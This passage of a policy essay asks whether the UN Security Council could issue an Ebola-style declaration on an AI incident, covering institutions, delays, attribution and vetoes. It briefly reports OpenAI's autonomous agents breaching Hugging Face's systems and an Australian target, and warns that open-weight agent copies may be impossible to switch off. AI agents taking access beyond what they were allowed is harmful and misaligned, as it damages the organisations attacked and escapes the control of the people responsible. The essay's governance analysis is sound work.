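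Ten days would be quick for the Security Council, which adopted the Ebola resolution twenty days after the presidents' letter and Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the September 11 attacks.

### Who would do the work

Resolution 2177 relied on institutions that could act on it. For AI, most of them have no equivalent.

| Role in 2014 | Who filled it | Nearest counterpart for AI | What the counterpart lacks |
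|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | WHO | The UN's scientific panel | Staff for emergencies |
| Declaring an alert and advising states | WHO's Director-General, under a treaty | None | The treaty |
| Coordination | UNMEER | A temporary mission under the Secretary-General | Engineers, and access to private systems |
| Direct help | Governments, UN agencies, charities | Developers, cloud companies, national cyber agencies | Any duty to help foreign states |

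The panel has the expertise and, on paper, the independence, since its forty members serve in a personal capacity and the UN does not review or approve its findings. It writes annual reports and occasional briefs on non-military AI, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident two months after OpenAI admitted its role, which was fast for a scientific body but would be too slow to help on day 10. Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for structural opacity, and governments would be less willing to trust its advice in a crisis if they could not see how its members had reached it.

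A counterpart to UNMEER would be easier to create. The Secretary-General could appoint a coordinator and draw staff from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the International Telecommunication Union, which already support the panel. UNMEER mostly needed aircraft, vehicles and people who could organise burials, all of which governments could lend. But an AI mission would need access to a company's model, its records and its customers' computers. The mission could help a ministry in a poor country find engineers and could pass on reliable instructions, but it would depend on the company and the cloud provider to stop the agents.

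### Speed, blame and the developer's home state

The Council would usually act too late to contain an incident. OpenAI's agents took two days to get from their first login details to wide access at Hugging Face, and the agents in the hypothetical scenario would have finished spreading before the Council voted. A declaration could still help with the recovery and calm the two neighbours.

There were also long delays before any diplomat was involved, and a resolution might shorten some of them. By Williams's account, OpenAI had recorded the Australian breach internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. Its first warning, 83 days after the breach, was an email on 10 September to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the message about a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The Council could ask states to name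 a contact point staffed around the clock, which would cost very little. Sharing reports would also help because, according to the UN panel, no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

Blame is harder to establish quickly. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know whose it was, and OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) noted that even then neither company had published the exact date of the attack. The NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that it can attribute to them. An Ebola-style finding partly avoids this problem because it can describe the extent of a danger without naming a culprit.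 The drafters would still need to know whether the incident was an accident or an attack, and in the first week they would depend on the developer and its government to tell them.

If that government is a permanent member, it can veto even a declaration. In theory, the United States might have to abstain on a mildly worded text under Chapter VI because it would be a party to the dispute. But Council members have rarely applied that rule, and an accident involving a private company is not obviously a dispute between states. The United States could also lead, as it did on Ebola, to keep the text mild and present itself as the source of help.

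If the agents ran on a Chinese open-weight model, Washington and Beijing might only argue with each other. The practical problem would be worse, since thousands of people could be running copies that the developer could not switch off. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

Losing a declaration to a veto would matter less than losing a binding resolution, because the General Assembly can also express alarm, ask states to share information and support a mission by the Secretary-General, as it did for UNMEER the day after the Council's vote in 2014. Its requests, like those in the illustration, would not bind states. The Assembly cannot take Chapter VII measures, so sponsors who wanted the declaration mainly as a step towards compulsory rules would still need the Council.
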